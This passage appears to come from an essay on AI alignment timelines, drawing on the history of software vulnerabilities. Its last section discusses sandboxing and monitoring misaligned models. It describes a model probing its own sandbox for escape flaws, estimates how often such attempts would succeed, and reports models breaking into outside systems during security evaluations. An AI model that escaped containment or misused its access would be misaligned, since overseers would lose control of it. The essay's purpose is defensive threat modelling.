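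**Fewer developers have to act.** Millions of programmers write software, but only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models. Suppose each company has an independent 90 percent chance of adopting a remedy within two years. The chance that all of them adopt it is 73 percent with three companies, 35 percent with ten, and almost zero with 1,000. Having so few companies makes alignment easier, as long as the number stays small and the remedy doesn't put the companies that adopt it at a competitive disadvantage. Yudkowsky's sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), argues that it always will, because a careless competitor can use the same tools and skip the checks.

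AI models already find old bugs much faster than people did, and they may also speed up alignment research. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* suggests that attackers would benefit too, but that defenders could still win if some solutions are hard to find but very hard to break once found. This happened in cryptography, where people kept breaking early ciphers but the best modern methods have withstood decades of expert attack.

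AI can speed up the development of more dangerous AI as well as alignment research, so the outcome depends on which it speeds up more. Suppose alignment needs eight years of research plus two years of testing and negotiation that AI can't shorten, and dangerous systems would arrive in 12 years. Alignment would be finished two years before they arrived. If AI makes all research five times faster, alignment takes 3.6 years, but the dangerous systems arrive after 2.4. These numbers are invented, and the time needed to build data centers could limit the speedup of AI development in the same way.

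### Three meanings of "solved"

The software record supports very different conclusions depending on what counts as a solution. The table covers the eight vulnerability classes compared earlier, from buffer overflows to Spectre, and counts years from each class's first public description.

| Meaning of "solved" | Median time | Most unusual case |
|---|---|---|
| An adequate remedy exists | 0 years, or 1.5 if remedies for memory errors must be fast enough for kernels and browsers | Spectre, with no full remedy after 8 years |
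| One major platform uses the remedy by default | 8.5 to 10.5 years | Buffer overflows, 47 years |
| The class has declined across all published software | At least 22 years | Format-string flaws, at most 13 years |

The second row gives a range because Rowhammer and Spectre have no default remedy yet. The third row gives a minimum because only format-string flaws have met that standard.

AI already differs from the first row, because adversarial examples have gone 13 years without an adequate remedy. The time to solve alignment therefore has two parts:

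T = R + A

R is the number of years until somebody finds a remedy, and A is the number of years until enough developers use it. We can learn a lot about A from the software record, but very little about R.

For one careful developer, A could be short. In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Coral estimates that building a new kind of system securely takes at least 50 percent longer than building it carelessly, or two more years, whichever is less. A one-year project would take at least 18 months, and a six-year project at least eight years. She calls this a very optimistic lower bound, and it assumes the people in charge have the right skills, which Yudkowsky considers rare. Even so, the estimate would have to be far too low for one developer to need decades to apply a known remedy.

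Suppose researchers find a remedy for alignment in 2031 and one company starts using it in 2033. If the other AI companies adopt it at the pace seen in Android, where memory errors fell sharply within about five years of Google's shift to safer languages, nearly all advanced models will have it by 2038. If adoption is as uneven as it has been on the web, where cross-site scripting shows no documented decline 18 years after a major framework began to prevent it, many models will still lack the remedy in 2051. The year 2031 is arbitrary, and changing it would shift the other dates by the same amount.

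| Meaning of "solved" | If others adopt quickly | If others adopt slowly |
|---|---|---|
| A remedy exists | 2031 | 2031 |
| One developer uses it | 2033 | 2033 |
| All developers use it | 2038 | After 2051 |

How widely developers must adopt a remedy for misalignment depends on how much damage one misaligned system could do. If aligned systems can detect and stop misaligned ones, the world may be fairly safe once the leading developers adopt the remedy. If a single misaligned system could cause a catastrophe, the last developer to adopt it matters as much as the first, and people would need to enforce its use instead of waiting for it to spread.

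### Containing a misaligned system

The software record applies directly to AI in one respect. Besides training a model to be safe, developers run it in a sandbox, limit the accounts and tools it can use, and monitor its actions, so that a misaligned model can do less harm. These safeguards depend on ordinary software, which has the usual vulnerabilities. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems during security evaluations.

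A model that can find hundreds of flaws in Firefox can also look for flaws in its own sandbox, and it may get many chances. A sandbox that stops all but one in 10,000 escape attempts would still fail about 100 times in a million attempts. Spectre and Rowhammer also matter because many AI agents are allowed to run code they write.

But known remedies are much easier to apply to a sandbox than to a web browser or an AI model. A sandbox can be small, and its main requirement, that the program inside can't reach anything outside without permission, is fairly easy to specify. Developers could write it in a memory-safe language or build it on a verified kernel such as seL4, which withstood attack in the helicopter tests. They can also have AI models search the sandbox for flaws before putting a less trusted model inside.

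Isolation works less well when the model has to be useful. An agent that answers email or deploys software needs access to the outside world, and a misaligned one could misuse that access without exploiting any flaw. elspood doubts that software security will decide the outcome with extremely capable AI, because such a system could probably find ways to escape that don't involve software. For the less capable systems that developers are testing now, better sandboxes and stricter permissions would prevent some accidents and give people more time to notice a misaligned model before it did serious damage.
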